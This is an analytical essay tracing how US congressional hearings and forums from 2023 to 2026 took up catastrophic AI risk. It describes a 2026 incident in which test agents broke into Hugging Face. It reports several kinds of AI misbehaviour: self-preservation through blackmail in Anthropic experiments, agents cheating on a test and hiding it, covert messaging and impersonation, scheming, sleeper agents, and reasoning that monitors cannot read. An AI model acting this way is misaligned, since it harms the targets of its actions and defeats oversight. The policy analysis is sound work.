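His observation is suggestive, but nobody outside the room can check it without a list of the answers. Even if the pattern is real, money may not be the cause, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. Staff of risk organisations also have an interest, because their employers exist to deal with the danger. People with an interest in AI do not always put the risk at zero either. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction six months earlier.

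Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, declined to name a figure for a different reason. Omaar told Miller that the probability of doom from AGI was in roughly the same range as for other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In a written statement, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023), Omaar had also called claims that developers are playing God misleading. The black-hole comparison is a useful reminder that a frightening scenario is not evidence. But physicists could answer that fear by pointing to cosmic rays, which have long produced more energetic collisions in nature without harm, and AI researchers have no comparable natural record.

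### Near-term harms, motives and solutions

According to Okezue Bell, president of the technology group Fidutam, one of the most contentious topics was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Many participants thought AGI could be achieved soon. Bell's group argued that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball into existential, large-scale risks", and Bell said that many people in the room saw work on present harms as a way to prevent later ones. On this view, senators don't have to choose between the two, at least where the same safeguards would help with both. That work would help less with the danger Bourgon described, of a capable system acting in ways its makers never intended.

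Omaar said participants also discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from a wish for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to govern. A company such as OpenAI might, for example, welcome rules that kept competitors out. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the regulatory capture theory.

Ng, one of the sceptics, had warned of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. In a letter to readers the following week, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, he nevertheless described "a rousing dialogue" with the senators.

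Some participants wanted more time for solutions. Russell complained that many people had said there was no risk, but nobody claimed to know how to control such systems. He told Miller that anyone who already had a solution would be entitled to their scepticism. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) proposed that developers should have to prove to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

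Schumer ended by listing four points he thought everyone could agree on, according to *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023). The third was that the country needed enforceable guardrails against both short-term and long-term risks. The fourth was that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems", and that the federal government had a role in making it happen quickly.

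Afterwards he told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. Young said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them. The opening question may have encouraged both reactions. Thirty seconds is long enough to give a number but hardly long enough to explain it, so a listener would mostly have noticed how widely the experts disagreed.

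### What the closed doors allowed, and what they cost

In May, Altman described his worst fear only in general terms, and no senator pressed him for details. Seven months later, the majority leader asked people from OpenAI, Anthropic and MIRI much the same question together, with critics present who could respond. Holding the session in private probably made that easier, although some people still refused to give a number.

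Because the forum was closed, almost none of the exchange is on record. The senators published Schumer's two statements and the written statements that sixteen of the seventeen participants had submitted beforehand. These documents contain the participants' prepared positions but not their replies when challenged. Miller's account gives individual responses to the p(doom) question from only three people, all of whom chose to talk to a reporter.

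Because the forum was closed, it is hard to hold participants to what they said there. Altman's hearings left a public record, so anyone can compare his enthusiasm for a licensing agency in May 2023 with his testimony two years later. But if Kaplan or Mądry gave senators an estimate of the risk in December 2023, the public can't compare it with what their companies say now.

### The roadmap of May 2024

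Rounds told reporters after the December forums that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but would not name them. On 15 May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, instead published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page list of suggestions for Senate committees. Its most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year.

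Catastrophic risk appears in four places. In the introduction, the senators named "potential doomsday scenarios" as the last of several dangers that had brought them together. In a section of about a page, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", they encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed industry standards. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to consider rules based on what a system can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks.

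Under national security, the senators asked committees to define AGI better, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. An appendix summarising the eighth forum, by then renamed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", records that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic and existential risks.

Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. The word "extinction" is absent, but the appendix does mention existential risk. The roadmap supports research into the risks of AI and funding for the government's new AI Safety Institute, but its list of basic research topics, which runs from transparency to security, doesn't name alignment. That omission concerns Schumer's own fourth point from December and is more telling than the absence of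 the word "extinction".

Tegmark was fairly pleased. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), he applauded the senators for recognising the risks from AGI and called for regulation as soon as possible. Groups concerned with present harms were much more critical. Maya Wiley, a civil-rights leader who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the framework focused almost entirely on investment that would bolster the big technology companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) called the framework a roadmap for developing AI and not a meaningful one for regulating it.

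The software industry's trade group welcomed the emphasis on innovation. Fortune (2024) concluded that the senators had "punted" on regulation. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that she had expected the shortcomings because this was "a guidance document" written for senators, many of whom would soon seek re-election.

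## How did risk organisations come to be invited in 2025 and 2026?

On 25 June 2025, less than seven weeks after Altman and three other executives had urged senators to leave the industry alone, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard from a risk organisation at an open hearing. The committee wanted to discuss how the United States could stay ahead of China, rather than AI safety.

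*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists three witnesses: Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network; Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic; and Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Beall's career suited the committee because he had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, which worked on the security of the most advanced models.

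### Rivalry with China as a way in

The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI. He spoke about stolen technology, smuggled chips and surveillance, but not about loss of control. The ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, raised loss of control before any witness spoke. He played a film clip, which he said came from *The Matrix*, and described it as humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He then said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would seek to surveil and suppress Americans.

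Krishnamoorthi had conflated two nearly opposite dangers, an AI that nobody controls and an AI that the Chinese Communist Party controls and uses for surveillance. But he concluded that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe", which applies to both.

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One was the familiar contest for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he said was not really between countries but "humanity against time." He said leading scientists were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems. He combined this warning with things the committee already wanted to hear, calling for tighter controls on chip exports and promising that America would outcompete China. He waited until the end to suggest a narrow dialogue with Beijing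 about the second race, and no member objected.

Framing AI as a competition with China let members discuss loss of control without first deciding that American companies were dangerous. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". It was a good question, because a country that wins a race with China is still exposed to the systems China builds. She had used up her time on energy and budget cuts, so she had to ask for the answers in writing.

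Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had been learning how AI systems work, said they would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall gave one that applied to everyone, saying the danger would start when an AI could build its own successors. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line, then repeated that America had to win the race. A year later he co-wrote a bill to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, according to the office of Rep. Lieu, his Democratic co-author.

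Moran's reply also shows the weakness of Beall's approach, which is that warning about the power of superintelligence gives legislators who see it as a prize a reason to hurry. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then asked whether it mattered if data centres were overseas.

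Members mostly asked Beall about chip smuggling, state laws, data centres and espionage. When Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about international norms for the most extreme uses of AI, Beall first discussed missiles and autonomous weapons. He had just turned to superintelligence, saying it might be as far above people as people are above snails, when Moulton's time ran out.

Still, fourteen members asked questions, and four of them (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Moran and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican) asked about AI that acts against people or escapes their control. In July 2023, when three much better-known risk witnesses testified, only Blumenthal had done so. After the hearing, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* expressed cautious optimism that the world's decision-makers might be rising to the challenge. The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most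 "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. That is generous, since the July 2023 panel had discussed superhuman AI at greater length, but interest had spread from a single chair to members of both parties.

### Clark's reassurance

Much of the hearing's most concrete evidence about misbehaving AI came from Clark, the company witness. In his opening statement, he described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if replaced. Clark said models from every major AI company behaved similarly in such tests, but nobody had yet seen this outside an experiment. He added that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China".

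In another Anthropic experiment, a model could allow the death of a man who planned to replace it. Krishnamoorthi asked whether it had done so. Clark began to explain that the company tests its models in extreme situations. Krishnamoorthi said the answer was therefore yes, and Clark replied, "Correct."

Dunn asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said he shouldn't be, because the companies do this research and publish it, increasingly with the government. He suggested paying attention to Chinese models, where similar behaviour might go unreported. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. When Clark said that Anthropic had shown that such "sleeper agents" were possible, and that one of its teams would need about a month to check a single model for them, Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

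The sharpest criticism of Clark came about a week later from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Mowshowitz agreed that Clark had said many helpful things, often well, but complained that he "constantly pulled back from the brink". He argued that Anthropic knows the situation is worse than the public realises and keeps quiet because it thinks this is good strategy. He was also disappointed by Clark's exchange with Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican. She asked how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given its staff's past roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Clark answered that the company had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

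This criticism is partly right. Publishing the discovery that a model will resort to blackmail tells people about the problem but doesn't fix it, so Clark had not given Dunn a reason to stop worrying. The charge that he hid what Anthropic knows is harder to sustain, because he volunteered the blackmail experiment in his testimony. He also said several times that extremely powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and he told Moran that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. Mowshowitz himself acknowledged that Clark was in a difficult position, since the committee may stop listening to a witness who sounds too alarmed.

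The difference between a company and a risk organisation was clearest in the last exchange of the morning, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for ideas on dealing with job losses. Clark recommended collecting data from AI companies, and when Khanna asked if he had anything else, he repeated that the place to start was data. Beall, who had no customers or investors to consider, said he feared a future in which people were not just unemployed but "unemployable", and that the digital utopia some in the industry promised would lead to the gulag. His answer was more vivid than Clark's, but he did not offer a remedy either.

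### Sanders sets up his own sessions

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, was more interested in extinction risk than most committee chairs. As the ranking member rather than the chair of the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, he could not call a hearing, so he organised other events.

Sanders first partnered with Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Combs (2025), in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, reported on their public discussion at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025. Jobs and the lack of regulation were prominent topics.

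By the following spring, Sanders had turned to the risk of human extinction from AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a panel of about 75 minutes that he held on 29 April 2026, livestreamed from the Capitol. The speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, appearing as an MIT physicist; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; and a fourth speaker from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese scientists joined online.

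All four agreed that prominent warnings of extinction, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Tegmark put the odds higher. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because Sanders had picked speakers who shared his concern. Schumer's forum in December 2023 had a wider mix of guests, and some of them put the probability at zero.

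Sanders also complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast. That leaves out Schumer's forum, though it was private and thinly attended.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Marc Andreessen, the investor who had sat with Tegmark in Schumer's second forum, criticised the inclusion of Chinese scientists. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could do the same. Beall had proposed talks with Beijing to a committee full of China hawks without trouble, because he presented them as something a country could safely hold while it was winning, whereas Sanders presented them as cooperation against a common danger.

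### After Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company whose chief executive had testified to the House Science Committee three years earlier. Semafor reported that the models were taking a test of their hacking ability and broke in to get the answers.

In this incident, AI agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. It was not loss of control in the full sense, since OpenAI was later able to disclose what had happened and let outsiders investigate. In 2023 Blumenthal had worried that his questions about runaway AI sounded like science fiction, but in August 2026 Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that OpenAI had "lost control of an AI model". Hawley also wrote, calling the incident "reckless" and demanding details, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals.

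More facts emerged over the summer, many from outside OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, writes that six research groups reported in early September that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. At about the same time Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought neither company was taking the dangers seriously. His post on X suggesting a pause in AI development went viral.

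Sanders cited Coxon's post in a letter inviting all senators to a private briefing. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue", he wrote. Curi (2026) disclosed the briefing a week ahead in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The hour-long briefing was planned for four o'clock on 16 September on Capitol Hill, with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

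Cotra's inclusion on the list was new because she had studied an actual case, while Hinton and Tegmark could tell senators what they feared, as they had for years.

Hinton attended the briefing. According to a report for the Greek edition of HuffPost, *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026), he said on his way out that there was perhaps a year left to set limits. After the bipartisan briefing and a conference that featured both Sanders and Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark has campaigned for this for years, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. There is no official record of which senators came or what they asked.

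Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy think senators should stop meeting about AI in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (November 2026), they called it a consequential mistake that Schumer had conducted so much of the Senate's work on AI that way. Their objection has less force against Sanders, because he had no power to call an open hearing, while Schumer, as majority leader, could have pressed for them. But the public knows no more about what Sanders's guests told senators than about what Schumer's guests did.

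### "Rogue AI", 30 September 2026

Two weeks later the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held an open hearing on the incident. Hawley, its chairman, called the session "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".

The day before, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), several heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, had lunch with President Trump at the White House, and Trump then signed a joint commitment with the industry that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said "because they're outstanding people". Hawley published an article the same day calling for compulsory tests.

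Hawley told the hearing that he had also invited Altman, who declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Altman had come willingly in May 2023, when he had a popular product and a proposal for a licensing agency. In 2026 he would have faced questions about a break-in. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the break-in the day before, and although the company called the suit "completely without merit", its lawyers may well have preferred that he not answer questions. Hawley, as chairman of this subcommittee, could not have subpoenaed him on his own authority.

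Five people did testify:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, the evaluator that had investigated the incident
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive and co-founder of Apollo Research, another evaluator
- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers

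Only the AI Futures Project among them is clearly a risk organisation. If evaluators are also counted, risk organisations had three of the five witness seats. None of the eighteen witnesses at the five hearings of 2023 and 2024 came from a risk organisation or an evaluator.

#### What the investigators knew

Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal".

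OpenAI had itself announced the break-in, and Altman could presumably have given the same figures, but he was absent, so the senators depended on Painter for them. They might have wanted an outsider's account anyway, because a company has an interest in making its own accident sound small. The finding that the agents had covered their tracks was particularly important, because a system that tries to hide its mistakes is harder to correct than one that makes them in plain view.

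Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, worried that the public would never learn of many such incidents. Kokotajlo's opening statement, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), supported this concern. He said there had been several rogue "swarms" of agents, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had been able to investigate only one of the incidents, and OpenAI had given it six days on site. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

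Painter therefore had evidence to give the Senate because OpenAI had granted METR access, and that evidence covered what OpenAI had allowed METR to see. Another company could refuse such access, which might leave a committee with no outside investigator to call.

Hobbhahn's evidence came from testing models. He said researchers were already seeing "scheming", by which he meant that models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers studying an OpenAI model the previous year had found that its reasoning was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand it.

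Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is one of the main ways to catch them misbehaving. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor a system whose reasoning was unreadable. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Training other models to translate the reasoning seemed to him "a very brittle solution". He called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

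#### The forecaster, the lawyer and the engineer

Kokotajlo testified mostly about what might come next. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and he put the chance of full automation of this research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. People would then be like a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs to explain what was going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had recently written that he barely looked at raw code any more.

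He also raised a problem for the evaluators beside him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received some safety training and got reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He said that as models get better at recognising tests, their behaviour in them will soon provide "almost no evidence" of how they will behave elsewhere. If he is right, METR helped the Senate more by reporting on what the agents had already done than it could have by testing models.

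In these five minutes, Kokotajlo spoke of "a recipe for disaster" and of a failure that people might not notice until it was too late. He did not mention extinction, although his organisation's scenario *AI 2027* has an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. He may have thought he did not need to, because the senators had just heard about 700 rogue agents.

Hawley was mainly interested in who should pay. "If you break it, you pay for it", he said, and he asked Ohm why that shouldn't be standard American law. Ohm answered that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might cover some of the damage. Criminal law was harder to apply, because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. Ohm wanted Congress to write clearer rules, including strict liability for the gravest harms, so that courts wouldn't have to spend years working them out.

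Gaudette testified about people who use AI as a weapon. He said AI had not created new ways to attack industrial equipment but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He described an attacker who, guided by an AI system, had targeted a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He warned that many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. None of this requires an AI to escape human control, so this testimony alone would not make Gaudette a risk witness.

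Senators also disagreed about whether caution would let China take the lead. Rivalry with China, which had given Beall his opportunity in 2025, was now mostly an argument against what the risk organisations were asking for.

### Why the invitations came

The Hugging Face incident is the most obvious reason for the change, and it must explain much of the September hearing, since it gave Hawley his subject and METR something to testify about. It can't explain the earlier invitations, because Beall testified thirteen months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in and Sanders held his April panel three months before the disclosure. In June 2025 the members' examples came from laboratory experiments, above all Anthropic's blackmail test. The incident also doesn't fully explain why Hawley invited METR, since he could have filled the whole panel with lawyers and security companies, which would have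 suited a hearing about a hack.

He chose METR because it had evidence that nobody else outside OpenAI could match. That reason explains Painter's inclusion well, as it does Cotra's part in the private briefing. It is a weaker explanation for Kokotajlo, who had not investigated anything, and it does not explain Beall's inclusion at all.

Former employees are more likely to have influenced the Sanders briefing, since Coxon's resignation helped prompt it. At the Rogue AI hearing, Kokotajlo began by describing his job at OpenAI and why he had left, before naming the organisation he leads. Hawley may have wanted him mainly as an insider. But Saunders and Toner had testified as insiders in 2024 without representing a risk organisation. By 2026 Kokotajlo was running one, so a single invitation could bring in both an insider and a risk organisation.

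Altman's refusal to attend explains the invitations least. It meant that no one from OpenAI was at the hearing to dispute what Painter and Kokotajlo said about the company. Nothing indicates that any of the five witnesses replaced him, and in June 2025 Clark's presence had not kept Beall from testifying. If Altman had come, Hawley would probably still have found the outsiders useful because they could contradict Altman.

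Who held the committee chairs seems to have mattered most. After the Hugging Face incident, House Democrats could only ask for hearings, while a Senate Republican who chaired a subcommittee could hold one. Sanders cared at least as much as Hawley about the danger, but because he held no chair, he could offer his guests only a livestream or a closed-door meeting.

A chair doesn't have to share a risk organisation's fears to invite it, although two hearings are limited evidence for this. Moolenaar didn't mention AI escaping control in his opening statement, and his question to Beall was about smuggled chips. Hawley had worried about the power of technology companies since at least 2023, when he showed little interest in loss of control, and his main question in 2026 was how to make those companies pay. Both men could use a risk organisation's testimony for a cause they already had. The organisations'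 invitations therefore depend on a few people keeping their posts. Hickok and Rotenberg note that the Senate will reconvene with a Democratic majority in January 2027, and Hawley will then lose his chair.

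## What do risk witnesses argue, and how are they answered?

Malo Bourgon of MIRI used five pages to argue to the senators at Schumer's December 2023 forum that humanity should expect to lose control of its future to AI. His argument was about machines that nobody had built yet. When Daniel Kokotajlo had five minutes to make a similar case to Hawley's subcommittee almost three years later, he could point to things that AI agents had already done.

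### MIRI's case in 2023

Bourgon first argued that AI would probably soon outperform people at most mental tasks. He admitted that dates are hard to predict, but said a growing number of researchers expected human-level systems within ten years. He expected progress to continue beyond that level, because once scientists automate a task such as chess, machines usually overtake the best people quickly and permanently. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power.

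He then argued that nobody understands how these systems work. Engineers design a learning algorithm and run it on enormous amounts of data to produce the model, so in his view developers "grow" an AI more than they build it. The model contains trillions of numbers that somehow produce the output.

He wrote that to get good results from a machine smarter than its makers, people would have to make it want what they want, which would require, at a minimum, a deep understanding of how it works. MIRI had worked on this problem for over a decade and judged that humanity was "nowhere near solving" it. A solution might take several generations.

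Bourgon argued that AI could destroy humanity without hating people. He pointed out that over the past 10,000 years people have wiped out many other species without hostility, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. He concluded that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment, the most likely result is human extinction. He also said that the AI of 2023 posed no such threat.

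The claim about opacity was the easiest to defend, since even the companies could not explain in detail why their models gave the answers they did. The claim that safety requires deep understanding is more doubtful. Doctors used some drugs safely for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and an AI might likewise behave well for reasons nobody can explain. Bourgon would presumably answer that doctors could learn from patients who died, whereas humanity would not get a second attempt. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the first attempt will probably fail.

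The comparison with other species is limited in a similar way, because it shows how a more intelligent species can destroy others without malice, but those animals did not design humans, test them or decide which ones to keep. Stuart Russell had given the Senate a more specific reason to expect conflict in July 2023. In what he called the King Midas problem, a machine that pursues exactly the goal it was given can do great harm if its makers specified that goal badly. He added that nobody knows what the goals of language models are.

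### Kokotajlo's case in 2026

Kokotajlo started from OpenAI's and Anthropic's plan to automate AI research, so he did not need to argue that machines would become generally intelligent. AI already wrote almost all of the companies' code. He gave them an even chance of automating the rest of the work by the end of 2028. They would then have swarms of AI researchers hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

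Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought this could happen within two years. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude made the code for training a small model three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. It also reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The rise is steep, but people still led about three-quarters of the work, and the last part of a job can be the hardest to automate.

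Kokotajlo then argued that people do not know how to make such systems trustworthy. He called alignment "more like psychology than engineering", and said that companies used to moving fast were likely to think they had solved a problem when they had only patched it. He gave the Hugging Face agents as an example.

He also expected such failures to become harder to notice. Models were recognising tests, and researchers could learn less and less about what models were doing from the reasoning they wrote out. Models were also becoming better than people at hacking, and some had already tried to fool grading systems or falsify the records of their own activity.

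If companies then put these systems in charge of designing their successors, a hidden fault could pass from one generation to the next. That last step is his inference, since no company had yet handed its research over to them completely.

### Which steps rest on observation?

| Step in the argument | What supports it | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully explain how large models work | Developers train them on data and cannot read the result | Observed |
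| AI will surpass people at nearly all mental work | Past results in games and rapid progress since | Forecast, with growing support |
| Companies will fully automate AI research | AI writes almost all the code and leads a growing share of projects | Forecast from an observed trend |
| Models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and hide it | The Hugging Face attack and dozens of smaller incidents | Observed |
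| People will find misbehaviour harder to detect | Models recognise tests, and people cannot follow some of their reasoning | Partly observed |
| People will lose control for good, and may die out | Analogies, and the lack of a known way to align such systems | Forecast |

Progress since 2023 has made Bourgon's opening claim much more plausible. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators at the same forum that the best model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. By the time Hobbhahn testified, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

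The evidence of misbehaviour also goes well beyond one case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report that METR published in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. METR recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped the closed environments meant to contain them, some invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

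Critics have questioned how people describe such findings. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cautions that many of the most worrying examples come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model conflicting instructions or threaten to shut it down. That applies to the blackmail test that Jack Clark described to the House in 2025, but not to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had set up a test of hacking skill and hadn't tempted the model to break into a real company.

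In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. He has a point, because a word that suggests rebellion can distract people from asking who deployed the agents and why nobody stopped them. But he didn't deny the events, and he reported some of the oddest details himself. For example, one agent posed as the administrator of a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a message board. It used a Cyrillic letter that looks almost identical to the Latin one in the real username.

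METR's Chris Painter distinguished evidence from prediction more carefully than Bourgon or Kokotajlo did. He opened *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) by telling senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". An evaluator is well placed to supply those facts, but they cover only the part of the argument that is based on observation.

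The weakest part of the risk witnesses' case is the step from misbehaviour to permanent loss of control. When agents cheat on a test and try to hide it, that is evidence that training can fail and that developers can miss the failure, but not that a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it, let alone kill everyone. Bourgon argued for that further conclusion in 2023 largely by analogy, and Kokotajlo left senators to draw it themselves. The 2026 case was therefore better supported than MIRI's had been, partly because it did not make the most extreme claim.

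### What they asked Congress to do

| Witness | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | Secure the supply of chips and the models themselves; require new models to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by outsiders; fund research into better tests |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | July 2023 | License developers and allow independent audits; spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable; set up secure laboratories to study defences against rogue AI |
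| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | July 2023 | Require a kill switch; force companies to recall systems that break the rules; ban algorithms that can decide to kill people |
| Bourgon, MIRI | December 2023 | Create an office that can license frontier AI; register advanced chips; form an international coalition against building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe |
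| Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | September 2026 | Require independent evaluation throughout development; strengthen monitoring; keep models' reasoning readable |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | September 2026 | Make the AI industry much more transparent; cut the share of computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, 10 per cent |

Russell wanted the law to require the use of a kill switch whenever an AI system copied itself or broke into other computers. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. His rule would have covered that case, but someone has to notice a break-in before they can use the switch, and these agents were hiding their activity.

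MIRI asked for much more than the July witnesses did. Bourgon proposed letting the government's AI Safety Institute stop a project if tests revealed a national-security emergency. In the longer run, he wanted countries to confine the hardware for frontier AI to a few large computer clusters, all under the same monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He also proposed smaller steps that Congress could take at once, such as providing more money to enforce existing export controls and supporting research into how to check whether a cluster is being used to develop AI.

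By 2026 the emphasis had moved from requiring permission to obtaining information. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hobbhahn recommended compulsory "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders would test a model while a company was still developing it and using it internally, not only once it was finished. His organisation, Apollo Research, had set out the reasoning the day before the hearing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It explained that the Hugging Face incident arose too early in development for a test just before release to have caught it. Much also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone.

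This partly addresses the problem Kokotajlo raised. If models behave well only when they recognise a test, evaluators need to see what the models do the rest of the time. But an embedded evaluator depends on the company for access, and access doesn't help much with reasoning that people can't read.

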